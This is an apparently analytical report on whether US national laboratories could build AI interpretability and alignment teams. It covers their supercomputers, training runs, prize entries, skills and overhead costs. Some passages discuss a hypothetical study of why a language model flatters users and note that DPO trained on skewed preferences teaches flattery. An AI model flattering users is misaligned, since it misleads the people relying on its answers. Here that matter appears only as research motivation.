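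Livermore researchers have led some studies and been partners on others. Bartoldson led the study of attacks, proposed its central hypothesis and did most of the writing. On the autoencoder paper, the first two authors are at San Diego and the other four are at Livermore. LLNL's conference lists include only its own staff, so they don't show how many of the 38 papers Livermore led. If university partners run most of the experiments, the laboratory has fewer people who could do this work alone than its publication record suggests, though those partners are obvious people to recruit.

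It is too early to tell whether other researchers will build much on these papers. Kulkarni and colleagues have put their code online and promised to release their trained models. They note that another group independently developed a similar method, AlignSAE, for language models at about the same time. Livermore and its partners are therefore working on a problem that specialists elsewhere care about, but they have competition. A good test in a year or two would be how many groups unconnected to Livermore have used the code or extended the method.

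The funding is less settled than the expertise. Both main-conference papers credit the same project in Livermore's laboratory-directed research (LDRD) programme, through which a laboratory spends a limited share of its budget on research it chooses itself. The LDRD effort behind the autoencoder paper, led by Sakla, aims to adapt models that handle text and images to specialised tasks. Interpretability helps with that, but a team that wanted to study deception in language models would probably need funding from a different project.

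## Supercomputing skills and machine learning engineering skills

Livermore researchers and their partners trained the new features in their autoencoder study on a single processor. A team studying a large language model would also need people who can run the model across many processors and change its activity while it runs. The laboratories employ many specialists in high-performance computing (HPC), who run very large calculations across many linked processors. They could do much of the engineering, but most would need help deciding what to measure and whether a result is meaningful.

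### An interpretability project step by step

Suppose a team wants to find out why a language model flatters its users. It picks Llama 3.1 70B, an older open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and goes through five steps. There appears to be no survey of how many HPC staff have the skills for each step, so the last column of the table is a judgement based on laboratory teams' past work and on job advertisements.

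| Step | Main skill | Do HPC staff usually have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Load the model across processors | Dividing data and computation between processors | Yes |
| Record its activations | Moving and storing very large files | Yes, but not choosing which text to use |
| Train a tool that splits the activations into features | Training neural networks | Some do |
| Turn features up or down | Changing a model's computations while it runs | Partly |
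| Check the effect | Designing experiments on language models | Rarely |

Loading the model mostly depends on having enough memory. At two bytes a parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes. Argonne's Aurora has 10,624 linked computers, or nodes. Each has six Intel processors with 128 gigabytes of memory apiece, according to *AERIS* (2025). The model therefore fits on one node but not on one processor. The larger Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes and needs two nodes.

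A team training a large language model can put successive layers on different processors. It can also split each layer among several processors, which then have to exchange results at every layer. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2023) recommends keeping a split layer within one node of Oak Ridge's Frontier, because the links between nodes are much slower than the links inside one. HPC staff plan simulations around the same limits on link speed.

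Next, the team records the model's activations, the numbers that a layer produces for each token (a word or part of a word). Each layer of Llama 3.1 70B produces 8,192 numbers per token. Recording one layer for a billion tokens, at two bytes a number, takes:

1,000,000,000 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 16.4 terabytes

All 80 layers would take about 1.3 petabytes.

HPC staff know this kind of storage problem well. Argonne's team for AuroraGPT, a series of language models for science, saves 232 gigabytes each time it backs up its 20-billion-parameter model. Each save takes 23.6 seconds (Foreman, 2026, *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*). At that speed, 16.4 terabytes would take about 28 minutes. The team also tried saving in the background so that training could continue. At first the saves competed with training for the network and crashed the job, so the team limited how many processors could write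 at once. Someone who has solved that problem could probably store activations without much trouble.

Choosing the text is a different skill. A billion tokens of ordinary web pages may contain so little flattery that the autoencoder never forms a feature for it, just as the one in Livermore's study had no feature for many common words. A researcher would probably add conversations in which users show the model bad poems and ask for its opinion.

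The third step often needs less computing than the first two. For a layer of this width, a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features, the number in Livermore's study, would have about 1.1 billion parameters. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) puts the memory for a common training method at 16 bytes or more per parameter. That comes to about 17 gigabytes, which fits on one processor. A million features would need about 275 gigabytes, and the team would have to split the autoencoder across processors too.

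An HPC specialist could handle the splitting. Choosing how strongly to discourage active features during training is harder. Too little pressure leaves several concepts mixed in one feature, and too much makes the autoencoder lose information it needs to reconstruct the activations well. Researchers mostly learn to judge this by training autoencoders and reading through the features.

To intervene, the team sets a candidate feature to zero, converts the features back into activations and passes them to the next layer. When the model is spread over several processors, the change has to be consistent on all of them. HPC staff know how to keep processors synchronised but may be unfamiliar with a language model's code. A university researcher who has only used one processor may have the opposite problem.

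Even if the model flatters users less when the feature is off, the feature may not represent flattery itself. It might respond to exclamation marks, which are common in flattering answers. Switching it off would then make the model less cheerful, but the model would still praise bad poems. The team could test the feature on flattery in a flat tone and on cheerful criticism. It should also switch off other features at random, in case any disturbance has the same effect, and check that the model can still answer ordinary questions.

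Laboratory physicists design controls like these for their own experiments, so the general skill isn't scarce, but fewer people know which mistakes are likely with language models. A laboratory could probably staff the first two steps from its own computing division and should concentrate its outside recruitment on the last.

### Queues, processors and software

Supercomputer users normally submit a job to a queue, say how many nodes and hours it needs, and wait for it to run. This suits a simulation that runs unattended for a day. But an interpretability researcher may want to switch off a feature in a model, read twenty answers and try another feature, dozens of times in an afternoon. She needs only a few processors, but she needs them immediately.

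The rules for large allocations favor big jobs. *Production Pre-Training at Scale* (Foreman, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) reports that INCITE, a Department of Energy programme that awards supercomputer time, seeks jobs that use at least 20% of the machine, or about 2,000 nodes on Aurora. The Llama project would use one or two nodes. Very large jobs can also hurt training, because using more nodes usually means processing more text before each update to the model. Beyond a certain point, this saves little time and makes training unstable.

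Argonne has a partial solution. *AuroraGPT* (Thakur, 2025) describes a service that keeps selected language models running on dedicated nodes, so users don't have to wait in the queue. It offers about 30 models, including Llama 3.1 405B. In May 2026 Argonne launched an inference service for users across the national laboratories, according to Nextgov's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* (2026). But the interface Thakur describes follows OpenAI's, which returns a model's answers but not its activations. An interpretability team would have to run its own copy of the model or get Argonne to extend the service.

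The processors are another obstacle. Frontier uses AMD chips and Aurora uses Intel chips, while developers write most machine learning software for Nvidia chips first. To train language models on Frontier, Dash and colleagues had to:

- convert Nvidia-specific code into a form that AMD chips can run
- build some components in advance, because the usual method of building them during a run failed
- get AMD's developers to help with versions of essential Nvidia libraries.

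On Aurora, some problems were harder to notice. When processors stopped responding to one another, the Intel communication library did not apply the time limit that should have ended the job, so a stalled job could use up its whole allocation. Argonne's engineers wrote a program that restarts a job when it stops producing output. One Friday night in May 2026, while nobody was watching, it detected a stalled training run after 30 minutes and restarted it on different nodes.

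A small team could avoid most of this by working on the laboratories' Nvidia machines, such as Perlmutter at Berkeley or Polaris and Sophia at Argonne. That would be a sensible choice for the Llama project, but it would make the exascale machines less useful for recruitment, because much of the work wouldn't run on them.

Software changes faster in machine learning than in simulation. A laboratory may use the same physics code for decades. One of the Genesis Mission's funded topics is translating old Fortran and C++ programs, according to a slide deck from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Argonne's training software, by contrast, is a modified copy of torchtitan, an open-source library that keeps changing. Foreman counts 46 rounds of updates from the original in seven weeks. After each one, the team trains a model for 50 steps and checks that the results exactly match the earlier ones.

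Some laboratory jobs still put simulation skills first. In October 2025, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory advertised for a postdoc to connect AI models to scientific simulations. The advertisement, *Bridging AI with Scientific Simulations* (2025), requires strong C and C++ programming and experience with job schedulers, but lists PyTorch, the standard machine learning library, only as desirable. That is reasonable for an infrastructure job, but someone hired for those skills might need months of training before joining an interpretability team.

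Recruits from AI companies would have skills to learn too. Python's machine learning libraries open thousands of small files when a program starts, so 50,000 copies starting together overwhelm a supercomputer's shared file system. Foreman's team copies the software to a few nodes, which pass it on to others, and can reach 4,096 nodes in about 12 and a half minutes. Copying file by file took one to two hours on more than 256 nodes. A company engineer may never have faced this problem and would need help from a colleague who has.

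### Language models trained on laboratory machines

Several teams have trained language models on these machines, though the early work was mainly about speed. In 2023, Dash and colleagues, most of them at Oak Ridge, tested models with 22 billion, 175 billion and a trillion parameters on Frontier. The processors reached 38%, 36% and 32% of their theoretical peak speed, respectively. The trillion-parameter model needed at least 14 terabytes of memory and ran on up to 3,072 processors, counting each half of an AMD chip as one. It trained for only ten steps because the researchers were looking for an efficient training method.

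Others have since improved on that method. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) describes a training method that keeps more traffic inside each node. In tests with 10- and 20-billion-parameter models on up to 384 processors, it was about 71% faster per processor than the next-best method the researchers tried.

AxoNN, an open-source training system, ran on many more processors. Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025) report in *Democratizing AI* that it reached 1.381 exaflops, 22% of the theoretical peak, with a 320-billion-parameter model on 32,768 Frontier processors. Each processor did 88.3% as much work in a run on 8,192 processors as in one on 512, but only 53.5% as much on 32,768, because more of the time went on communication. Each test again lasted ten steps.

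Company systems are now much faster. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (November 2026), which describes software in Nvidia's open-source training library, reported 13 exaflops on 12,288 Nvidia processors. That is more than nine times AxoNN's speed on Frontier, with fewer than half as many processors. Newer chips probably account for much of the difference, but a laboratory could hardly recruit researchers by promising faster training than a company offers.

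The AxoNN team also ran an experiment much closer to safety research. It trained Llama models on Wikipedia articles, then gave each model the beginning of an article and checked whether it could reproduce the last 50 tokens exactly. After six passes through the articles, models with 1 to 13 billion parameters had memorised less than 1% of them, while two 70-billion-parameter models had memorised 47% and 67%. The 405-billion-parameter model could already reproduce more than 10% of a control group of articles before the experiment began. Goldfish Loss, a technique that leaves some tokens out of the training calculation, reduced memorisation to about the level of the control group.

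Testing only small models would have been misleading here, which is a good argument for safety research on large ones. But the 405-billion-parameter model needed only 128 Frontier processors (16 nodes), 1/256 of the number used in the record run. The researchers worked at the University of Maryland, an institute in Tübingen and the University of California, Berkeley, not at a national laboratory. They got computing time through INCITE, and staff at Oak Ridge and Berkeley Lab helped them with the runs. A researcher who wants to use Frontier doesn't have to take a job at Oak Ridge, so the supercomputers are a weaker recruiting advantage than they appear.

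AuroraGPT is a better test of the laboratories' own staff, because Argonne employees lead it and have trained models for months instead of a few steps. Argonne funds it as laboratory-directed research. The stated aim in Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AuroraGPT* is to build models with between 8 billion and 400 billion or more parameters. By December 2025 the team had trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, using 64 nodes, according to Foreman (2025), in *AuroraGPT*. Foreman gives the state of the other main runs on 3 August 2026:

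| Parameters | Nodes | Training text so far | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 256 | 7.77 trillion tokens | Finished |
| 20 billion | 512 | 605 billion tokens | 13% of target |
| 20 billion | 256 | 159 billion tokens | 3% of target |
| 80 billion | 512 | Almost none | Failed at step 14 |

The 80-billion-parameter model failed with three training methods, and the last attempt alone used about 6,100 node-hours. Foreman attributes the failures to the limited precision of the number format and recommends a slower start and limits on the size of each update. The AxoNN team had estimated that an 80-billion-parameter model could train on 2 trillion tokens in 25.5 days on 8,192 Frontier processors. Frontier is a different machine from Argonne's, but Argonne's experience suggests that a good speed test is not evidence that a team can finish training a model.

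Aurora can support larger runs. Vooturi and colleagues at Intel, which made Aurora's chips, used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens. The model averaged 67.0 on nine standard tests, close to the 68.5 of a similar open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Their 220-billion-parameter model kept about 90% efficiency on 12,288 GPU tiles (each half a GPU), though they trained it on only 100 billion tokens. Because Intel employees did this work, the results are better evidence of what the machine can do than of laboratory staff's skills.

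AuroraGPT has also produced tools that other laboratory researchers can use. The team cut the time to index 2 trillion tokens from about an hour to two minutes and wrote software for converting models between formats. One of its groups evaluates models for safety and plans to test them for dangerous biological, chemical and cyber knowledge. Another works on fine-tuning and alignment, which in practice means training a model on human judgements of its answers. This experience is more relevant to alignment research than setting another speed record.

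One of the team's mistakes involved a misleading measurement. Foreman and colleagues describe a model whose training loss (its error in predicting the next token) fell normally, while its score on a set of school science questions stayed at the level of guessing for more than 17,000 steps.

The cause was rounding. Some of the model's parameters started at exactly 1.0, and just above that value the number format could only store numbers about 0.0078 apart. Each update was about 0.000016, so it rounded to nothing and those parameters never changed. When the team used a more precise format, a 20-billion-parameter model's score rose from 27% to 44% within 800 steps. The team now recommends testing a model regularly during training instead of relying on the loss. These engineers have some of the judgement that interpretability work requires, although they learned this lesson slowly.

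### Retraining staff and using coding agents

Argonne already teaches HPC users to train language models. Foreman gave his August 2026 talk at the laboratory's summer course in extreme-scale computing, for people who know HPC but may be new to language models. Other speakers that day covered the basics of language models and ways to divide them among processors.

Foreman works in both fields. Argonne National Laboratory's *Sam Foreman* describes him as a computational scientist who co-leads AuroraGPT's training team and also develops machine learning methods for lattice quantum chromodynamics, which simulates the forces between quarks. Laboratories have plenty of staff with similar physics backgrounds, and some of them could probably take up model training too. A day of talks would be enough to teach someone to start a training run, but learning to spot misleading features would take months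 of practice with people who already do it.

AI coding agents, which can inspect files, write and edit code, run programs and use other software tools, could shorten the engineering part of that training. In July 2026 nearly 100 Livermore students, mentors and staff took part in a one-day clinic on agents with colleagues from seven other Department of Energy sites, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *LLNL students, mentors put agentic AI tools to work at cross-laboratory clinic* (2026). Most of the Livermore participants used agents to inspect X-ray scans of 3D-printed lattices for broken or missing struts. The organisers warned that agents' work needs careful review and validation. The clinic shows interest in agents, but nobody measured how much time they saved, so it isn't evidence that they speed up research.

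Agents should help most where a test can show whether they have succeeded. For example, an agent converting Nvidia code for AMD chips can run both versions and compare the numbers. Argonne's 50-step check would work the same way for library updates. The rounding error would have been harder to catch, because the training loss was falling and an agent told to reduce it would have found nothing wrong. Someone had to think of checking the science questions as well, and an interpretability team would have to make that kind of decision every week.

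The agents could still widen the pool of recruits. An interpretability researcher who has never used a job queue or an AMD chip could get an agent to write the scripts and convert the code, so the laboratory could hire her for her research judgement and let her learn the machine gradually. She would still need an experienced colleague to approve large jobs, because failures can waste a lot of computing time. One failure at Argonne used 6,100 node-hours. The Genesis slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory similarly recommend that when agents run multi-step simulations, a person should review the plan and approve any compute-intensive step.

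## Machine learning results from laboratory teams

The laboratories' finished models are better evidence of research ability than their training runs, because a team can train a model on a supercomputer without the model being good. Most of the models they publicise are scientific ones that forecast weather, design proteins or predict the forces between atoms. Several were entries for the Gordon Bell Prize, a yearly award for high-performance computing. The prize mainly rewards skill with very large computers, so winning it does not necessarily show that a laboratory is strong in machine learning.

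### What the Gordon Bell Prize rewards

The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, presents the Gordon Bell Prize at SC, the annual supercomputing conference. The prize is worth $10,000, and the judges usually pick six finalists (Peckham, *Inside the Gordon Bell Prize Finalist Projects*, 2022). It is meant to track progress in parallel computing and to reward new uses of it in science, engineering and data analysis, according to SC26, the 2026 conference. The judges may also consider how important the problem is (HPCwire, *Presenting the Finalists for the 2024 Gordon Bell Prize*, 2024). A separate prize for climate modelling began in 2023 and will run for ten years. Neither prize requires a machine learning model to be more accurate than its rivals.

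Gordon Bell Prize entrants usually report speed in calculations per second. These figures are easy to misread because processors work faster when they store each number less precisely. Swayne (2026) reported in *10-Member Team Drawn from Chinese Institutions Wins 2026 Gordon Bell Prize* that the 2026 winner, a quantum chemistry simulation, ran at 1.456 exaflops in double precision and 5.626 in mixed precision on the same Chinese machine. Neural networks tolerate low precision well, so they can run faster than most physics codes, but a speed record is weak evidence of what a network learned.

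The table lists the main machine learning entries with laboratory authors from 2018 to 2025. The special prizes are the climate prize and an earlier prize for COVID-19 research.

| Year | Entry | What the machine learning did | Laboratories' part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Climate segmentation | Marked storms on weather maps | Berkeley led, Oak Ridge took part | Shared the main prize |
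| 2020 | Deep Potential | Predicted forces between atoms | One author had a Berkeley Lab post | Won the main prize |
| 2021 | Carbon at extreme pressure | Predicted forces between atoms | Sandia developed the method | Finalist |
| 2022 | GenSLMs | Modelled virus genomes | Argonne led | Won a special prize |
| 2024 | MProt-DPO | Designed proteins | Argonne led | Finalist |
| 2024 | ORBIT | Forecast weather | Oak Ridge led | Finalist, special prize |
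| 2025 | AERIS | Forecast weather | Argonne led | Finalist, special prize |
| 2025 | ORBIT-2 | Added detail to coarse weather data | Oak Ridge led | Finalist, special prize |
| 2025 | Light and quantum materials | Predicted forces between atoms | One author each from Argonne and SLAC | Finalist |

AxoNN, the language-model training system, was another finalist in 2024, with a university team.

None of the entries since 2024 won. The main prize went to a molecular simulation in 2024 and to a tsunami warning system in 2025. The tsunami team came from Livermore, the University of Texas at Austin and the University of California, San Diego, according to AI Magazine's *The Gordon Bell Prize Winners Using Nvidia Supercomputers*. Livermore also led the climate model that won the first climate prize, according to insideHPC's *At SC25, 26-Member Team Wins ACM Gordon Bell Prize*. Both Livermore projects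 calculate the physics directly. Laboratories are still among the best in the world at this kind of simulation, which takes different skills from machine learning.

Laboratories now face competition from companies in simulation as well. In 2026, none of the ten winners of the main Gordon Bell Prize worked at a US laboratory. One of that year's finalists for the climate prize came from a Chinese company, whose physics-based weather model ran on 24,576 Chinese accelerators (赵, 2026, *2026年度戈登·贝尔气候建模奖发布，中国企业首次入围*).

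### Finding storms in climate simulations

The 2018 winner, *Exascale Deep Learning for Climate Analytics* (Kurth, Treichler and colleagues, 2018), is a good example of what a laboratory and a company can each contribute. Climate simulations produce far more weather maps than anyone could read, so the team trained a neural network to label every pixel of a map as part of a tropical cyclone, part of an atmospheric river (a long band of moist air that can bring floods) or neither.

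About 98.2% of the pixels belonged to neither kind of storm, so a network that never found a storm would still label that share of pixels correctly. The team therefore gave mistakes on storm pixels more weight during training. Weighting each class by the inverse of its frequency made the calculation unstable in low precision because cyclones are so rare, so the team used the inverse square root of the frequency instead.

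It also used a stricter measure than the share of correct pixels:

score = area where prediction and label overlap ÷ area that either one covers

Suppose the network marks 100 pixels as a cyclone and the label also marks 100, but only 80 pixels are in both. Together they cover 120 pixels, so the score is 80/120, or 67%. The team's best network averaged 73%. It was a modified version of DeepLabv3+, which Google researchers had designed for ordinary photographs. A second network, adapted from a university design called Tiramisu, averaged 59%.

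No outside group had a result on the same data, so the 73% can't be compared with a company's best. Another weakness is that the labels came from older software that applied fixed rules about wind, pressure and moisture, and the network was trained to reproduce those labels. Where the rules were wrong, a network that identified a storm correctly would have scored lower.

The speed was much easier to judge. Training peaked at 1.13 exaflops on 27,360 Nvidia processors in Oak Ridge's Summit, and it was among the first deep learning runs to pass one exaflop. Nvidia supplied much of the expertise. Six of the 12 authors worked there, and the others were mostly at Berkeley Lab. Thorsten Kurth, who led the prize-winning project, was at Berkeley Lab in 2018 but was publishing from Nvidia by 2022.

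### GenSLMs and a stronger rival

In *GenSLMs* (2022), Zvyagin, Brace and colleagues, a team led by Argonne, trained a language model on genomes with the goal of recognising dangerous new variants of the COVID-19 virus. The model treated a genome as text made of codons, the three-letter groups in which cells read genes. Its vocabulary was the 64 possible codons, and it learned to predict which one comes next. The virus's genome has about 30,000 letters, or roughly 10,000 codons, which was a long text for a language model in 2022.

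The team first trained its models on 110 million gene sequences from bacteria and similar organisms, then on 1.5 million genomes of the virus. The models had between 25 million and 25 billion parameters. They ran on Argonne's Polaris, on an Nvidia supercomputer and on specialised chips from Cerebras. Researchers from both companies and several universities joined the project.

The paper reports about 1.63 zettaflops of training (1.63 thousand billion billion calculations) and a sustained speed of 121 petaflops. At that speed, the whole amount would take less than four hours:

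1.63 × 10²¹ ÷ 1.21 × 10¹⁷ per second ≈ 13,500 seconds

The hard parts were processing long sequences efficiently on several kinds of hardware and thinking to use codons. Using codons was an early idea, and others soon advanced the field further.

Two years later, *Sequence modeling and design from molecular to genome scale with Evo* (Nguyen, Poli and colleagues, 2024) described Evo, a 7-billion-parameter genome model. Most of the team worked at Stanford or the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, and the AI company Together AI also took part. The researchers tested how well several models could predict the effects of mutations on bacterial proteins without further training on the task. Evo beat every other DNA or RNA model in the test, including GenSLMs. This was surprising because GenSLMs had been trained only on the protein-coding parts of genomes, which should have helped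 it here.

The comparison is a little unfair to Argonne. Evo's developers chose the test and had two more years of research to build on, and Argonne had designed its model for virus variants. But a laboratory that wants to stay competitive has to keep improving a model after the model wins a prize. That takes a permanent team, and the GenSLMs researchers came from many institutions for one project.

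### Weather models and company competition

Weather forecasting offers the clearest comparison with companies, because everyone can test their models against the same past weather. Argonne's AERIS is a diffusion model, which gradually turns random noise into a plausible forecast. Repeating this with different noise produces a range of forecasts. If 40 of 50 forecasts show a hurricane crossing Louisiana, the estimated chance of that outcome is 80%.

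To train it on Aurora, the team had to divide the globe among processors. Their method, SWiPe, splits the map into small windows and spreads them across the machine while limiting how much data the processors exchange. Training reached over 11 exaflops in mixed precision on more than 60,000 GPUs, according to ALCF's *Argonne researchers and supercomputers contribute to four projects named Gordon Bell Prize*.

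ALCF also says that AERIS outperformed "conventional models" and that its forecasts stayed stable for 90 days. A forecast is stable if its weather still looks realistic, with winds and temperatures in normal ranges. It need not be accurate, and nobody can predict a particular day's weather three months ahead. Many earlier AI models began producing unrealistic weather well before 90 days.

The conventional benchmark in weather forecasting is the ensemble forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) reported that Google DeepMind's model, GenCast, was more accurate than that forecast on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. Training took about five days on 32 of Google's chips. By 2025, therefore, a model had to do more than outperform conventional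 forecasts to take the lead. ALCF gives no score for AERIS against GenCast, although an applicant from a company would ask about that comparison first.

Thirteen of the 15 authors work at Argonne, including Sam Foreman of AuroraGPT. One of the other two, Tung Nguyen of the University of California, Los Angeles, had previously led the development of ClimaX, an influential weather model. Argonne's large share of the authors is a much stronger sign of in-house ability than the 2018 prize, where half the authors came from one company.

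Oak Ridge's ORBIT-2 has a different task, known as downscaling. It takes coarse weather or climate data and fills in local detail, such as a valley that is colder than the hills around it. ORNL claims that ORBIT-2 produces results in milliseconds "at close to 99 percent accuracy". The figure probably refers to R², a measure of how much of the variation in the real data a model reproduces:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors ÷ sum of squared differences from the average)

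A high R² is easy to get for temperature over a large area. The coarse map already shows that Florida is warmer than Minnesota, and such regional differences account for most of the variation. A model could therefore score well and still miss a cold valley. Comparing ORBIT-2 with a simple smoothing of the coarse map, and with the best downscaling models from companies and universities, would be more informative.

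FourCastNet shows how quickly a lead can disappear in this field. Nvidia led the project, and two of the 13 authors were at Berkeley Lab. When Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues released *FourCastNet* in February 2022, it was one of the first AI models to approach the accuracy of conventional forecasts at high resolution. Nine months later Huawei released Pangu-Weather. Bi, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks*, compared the errors of five-day forecasts of geopotential, a standard measure of pressure patterns about 5.5 kilometres up:

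| Model | Developer | Error (m²/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | Huawei | 296.7 |
| Conventional forecast | European Centre | 333.7 |
| FourCastNet | Nvidia, Berkeley Lab and universities | 462.5 |

Huawei's Pangu-Weather had 36% lower error than FourCastNet. Nvidia fell behind too, so the problem was not specific to laboratories. The result shows that a team with excellent hardware and engineers can still lose to a group with a better design. Huawei's network treated height as a third dimension, and the team trained separate networks for time steps of different lengths, so a five-day forecast needed fewer steps and accumulated less error.

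### Four tests of competitive work

The first test of a machine learning model is its accuracy against rival models, but laboratories often compare its speed with that of traditional methods instead. DOE's *Advances In AI for Science*, a set of slides about models from its laboratories, describes LUMINA, which screens possible failures on the electricity grid. LUMINA checks about 43,000 scenarios in five minutes, while a traditional solver checks about 30. Physics software then verifies the most dangerous cases. Grid operators would benefit greatly from that speed, but a company's neural network would also be much faster than a traditional solver. Most of the speed-ups in the slides are of this kind, including searches for magnetic materials that run over 100 times faster.

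The laboratories' best work by the second test, adoption by others, is in materials science. OLCF's *Gordon Bell Prize finalist* describes the 2021 carbon entry, which used machine-learned forces to simulate diamond under extreme pressure on Summit. The method, SNAP, came from Sandia, a weapons laboratory. It fits a fairly simple formula to the results of computationally demanding quantum calculations, and it comes with LAMMPS, a free Sandia program that materials scientists use worldwide. Newer neural networks are usually more accurate than SNAP, but researchers still use it because it is fast and already part of their software.

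There is less evidence so far that the weather models, AERIS and ORBIT-2, are used in practice. In their announcements of the 2025 finalists, ALCF and ORNL don't name any forecasting service that uses either model. Other laboratory tools have spread mainly within the research system. Osprey, an AI agent that helps people operate particle accelerators, runs at eight facilities, according to DOE.

Publication is harder to judge because prize entries appear at a supercomputing conference. ORNL reported that the ORBIT team won Best Paper at SC25, which is a real distinction, but SC's reviewers mainly know about computing performance. Reviewers at NeurIPS or ICML would press harder on rival models and missing controls. Some of the same people also publish at those conferences. Argonne researchers worked with Nguyen and others on Stormer, a weather model that appeared at NeurIPS in 2024, so Livermore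 is not the only laboratory whose staff can meet that standard.

The last test is whether laboratory staff lead the author list. Announcements can mislead, because laboratories also take credit for projects that only used their computers. ORNL announced five finalists in 2025, but ETH Zurich led one of them, and researchers at Georgia Tech and New York University produced another. Argonne announced four, but the University of Southern California led two of them. Both lists included the same cosmology simulation and quantum materials project.

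The machine learning entries vary just as much. Oak Ridge employs at least 15 of the 18 people it names on ORBIT-2, including Isaac Lyngaas, who also worked on the early language-model tests on Frontier. Only one of the 2020 winner's eight authors, Lin Lin, had a laboratory post, and he was also a professor at Berkeley. The method came largely from Princeton and Chinese institutions, and the team used Oak Ridge's computer to simulate more than 100 million atoms.

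An even clearer case in the DOE slides is a set of enzymes that David Baker's group at the University of Washington designed with AI and described in *Nature* in 2026. The national laboratories provided X-ray sources for checking the enzymes' structures. This is valuable science, but it doesn't mean that the laboratories have staff who could build an AI model for designing enzymes.

AERIS and ORBIT-2 do well on leadership, and SNAP does well on both leadership and adoption. No entry in the table clearly passes all four tests. A company model such as GenCast does better on accuracy, and its developers also publish in leading journals.

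### From scientific models to interpretability

The work closest to alignment research among the prize entries is MProt-DPO, Argonne's protein designer. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) to train language models on human preferences. The method takes pairs of answers, a preferred one (w) and a rejected one (l), and adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

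loss = −log σ(β[log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l))])

Here p is the probability that the model now gives an answer, p₀ is the probability before this training, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. The loss falls when the model favors the preferred answer more than it did before this training.

Argonne's engineers have run direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard alignment method, on several of the world's largest supercomputers. They used it on proteins instead of chatbot answers, and ranked the proteins by laboratory measurements and simulations. This gave them a good way to tell which protein was better, since they could measure, for example, how fast an enzyme works. With a chatbot, people may prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one, and DPO will then teach the model to flatter. Much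 of alignment research involves finding and correcting such mistakes in the preferences, and the protein work gives little practice at that.

Interpretability has a similar difficulty, because researchers have no record of which features a language model really uses. They can check a forecast against the next day's weather, and LUMINA's warnings against a physics simulation, but for interpretability they have to devise controls like those in the flattery project. Scientists who have only worked with good reference data could find this frustrating, or could trust a neat result too soon.

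The scientific record is fairly strong evidence that Argonne and Oak Ridge could supply a team's engineers, but weak evidence that they could supply the people who choose what it studies.

A laboratory could get better evidence cheaply by asking some of its weather modellers to study their own model, AERIS. They might look for a feature that responds to hurricanes, turn it down, and rerun the five-day forecast for Hurricane Laura, which struck Louisiana in 2020. If the feature represents hurricanes, the storm in the forecast should weaken while the weather over Europe stays much the same. Meteorologists could check the result against a storm they know well. A few months of this work would show which staff enjoy it and are good at it, before the laboratory made any outside offers.

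## Paying for a team: projects, proposals and overhead

Even a few months studying AERIS would need a budget. Laboratory researchers record their hours against charge codes, each tied to a project with its own sponsor and spending limit. A weather modeller who wanted to spend a day a week looking for hurricane features would need a code for that day, whereas at a company her manager could just agree to it.

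Many researchers charge their time to several projects at once. One at Argonne might spend half her time on a weather project, 30% on work for another agency and 20% on an idea of her own that the laboratory has agreed to fund. If the agency's project ends, she has to find other work for that 30%. The laboratory can pay for that time from overhead for a while, but that raises the cost of everyone else's projects.

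### Three sources of money

Most of the money comes from the Department's own research programmes. A programme office publishes a call on a topic, researchers send in proposals, reviewers score them, and the winners get money for a specific project, often for three years. Congress still has to provide the money each year.

Other agencies and companies pay for what the Department of Energy calls Strategic Partnership Projects. These made up $4.0 billion of the laboratories' $23.7 billion cost base in fiscal 2025, according to the department's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026). The share was 10% at Argonne and 29% at Sandia. The Department of Homeland Security, already a partner of Oak Ridge's AI security center, might sponsor tests of AI systems, for example.

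Outside sponsors also pay the Department an administrative charge, which it changed on 1 October 2025, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Notice of Upcoming Change to Department of Energy (DOE) Federal Administrative Charge* (2025). Berkeley Lab has a separate overhead charge for projects funded by NNSA or by defence, homeland security or intelligence agencies, according to its *Requirements and Policies Manual*.

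The third source of funding is laboratory-directed research and development (LDRD), which paid for AuroraGPT and Livermore's autoencoder study. It is the most likely first source for an interpretability team because no programme office has to be interested in the work.

### What one researcher costs

A sponsor pays far more than a researcher's salary:

yearly cost = salary × (1 + benefits rate) × (1 + overhead rate)

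Benefits include health insurance and retirement contributions. Overhead pays for buildings, administration and security, and also for LDRD.

Overhead usually comes in layers. Fermilab's *Indirect Stack FY20 v FY21 method and impact* gives provisional rates for fiscal 2020 at the particle physics laboratory near Chicago. The effective rate on labour was 93.21%. Four of the listed charges produce it: 12.4%, 42.75%, 18.75% and 1.4%. They add up to only 75.3%, but each one applies to a total that already includes the earlier ones:

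1.124 × 1.4275 × 1.1875 × 1.014 ≈ 1.932

Fermilab's benefits rate varies with the type of employee. The calculation below assumes 35% for a researcher on $185,000.

| Yearly cost | One researcher | Team of twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $185,000 | $2.22 million |
| Benefits at 35% | $64,750 | $0.78 million |
| Overhead at 93.21% | $232,792 | $2.79 million |
| Total | $482,542 | $5.79 million |

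Over three years the team would cost about $17.4 million before pay rises, travel or equipment. A benefits rate of 25% or 45% would lower or raise the cost of each researcher by about $36,000 a year. Fermilab's rates are six years old, and a laboratory built around particle accelerators may have quite different overhead from Argonne or Livermore. Anyone planning a real team should therefore get current rates from the laboratory's finance office.

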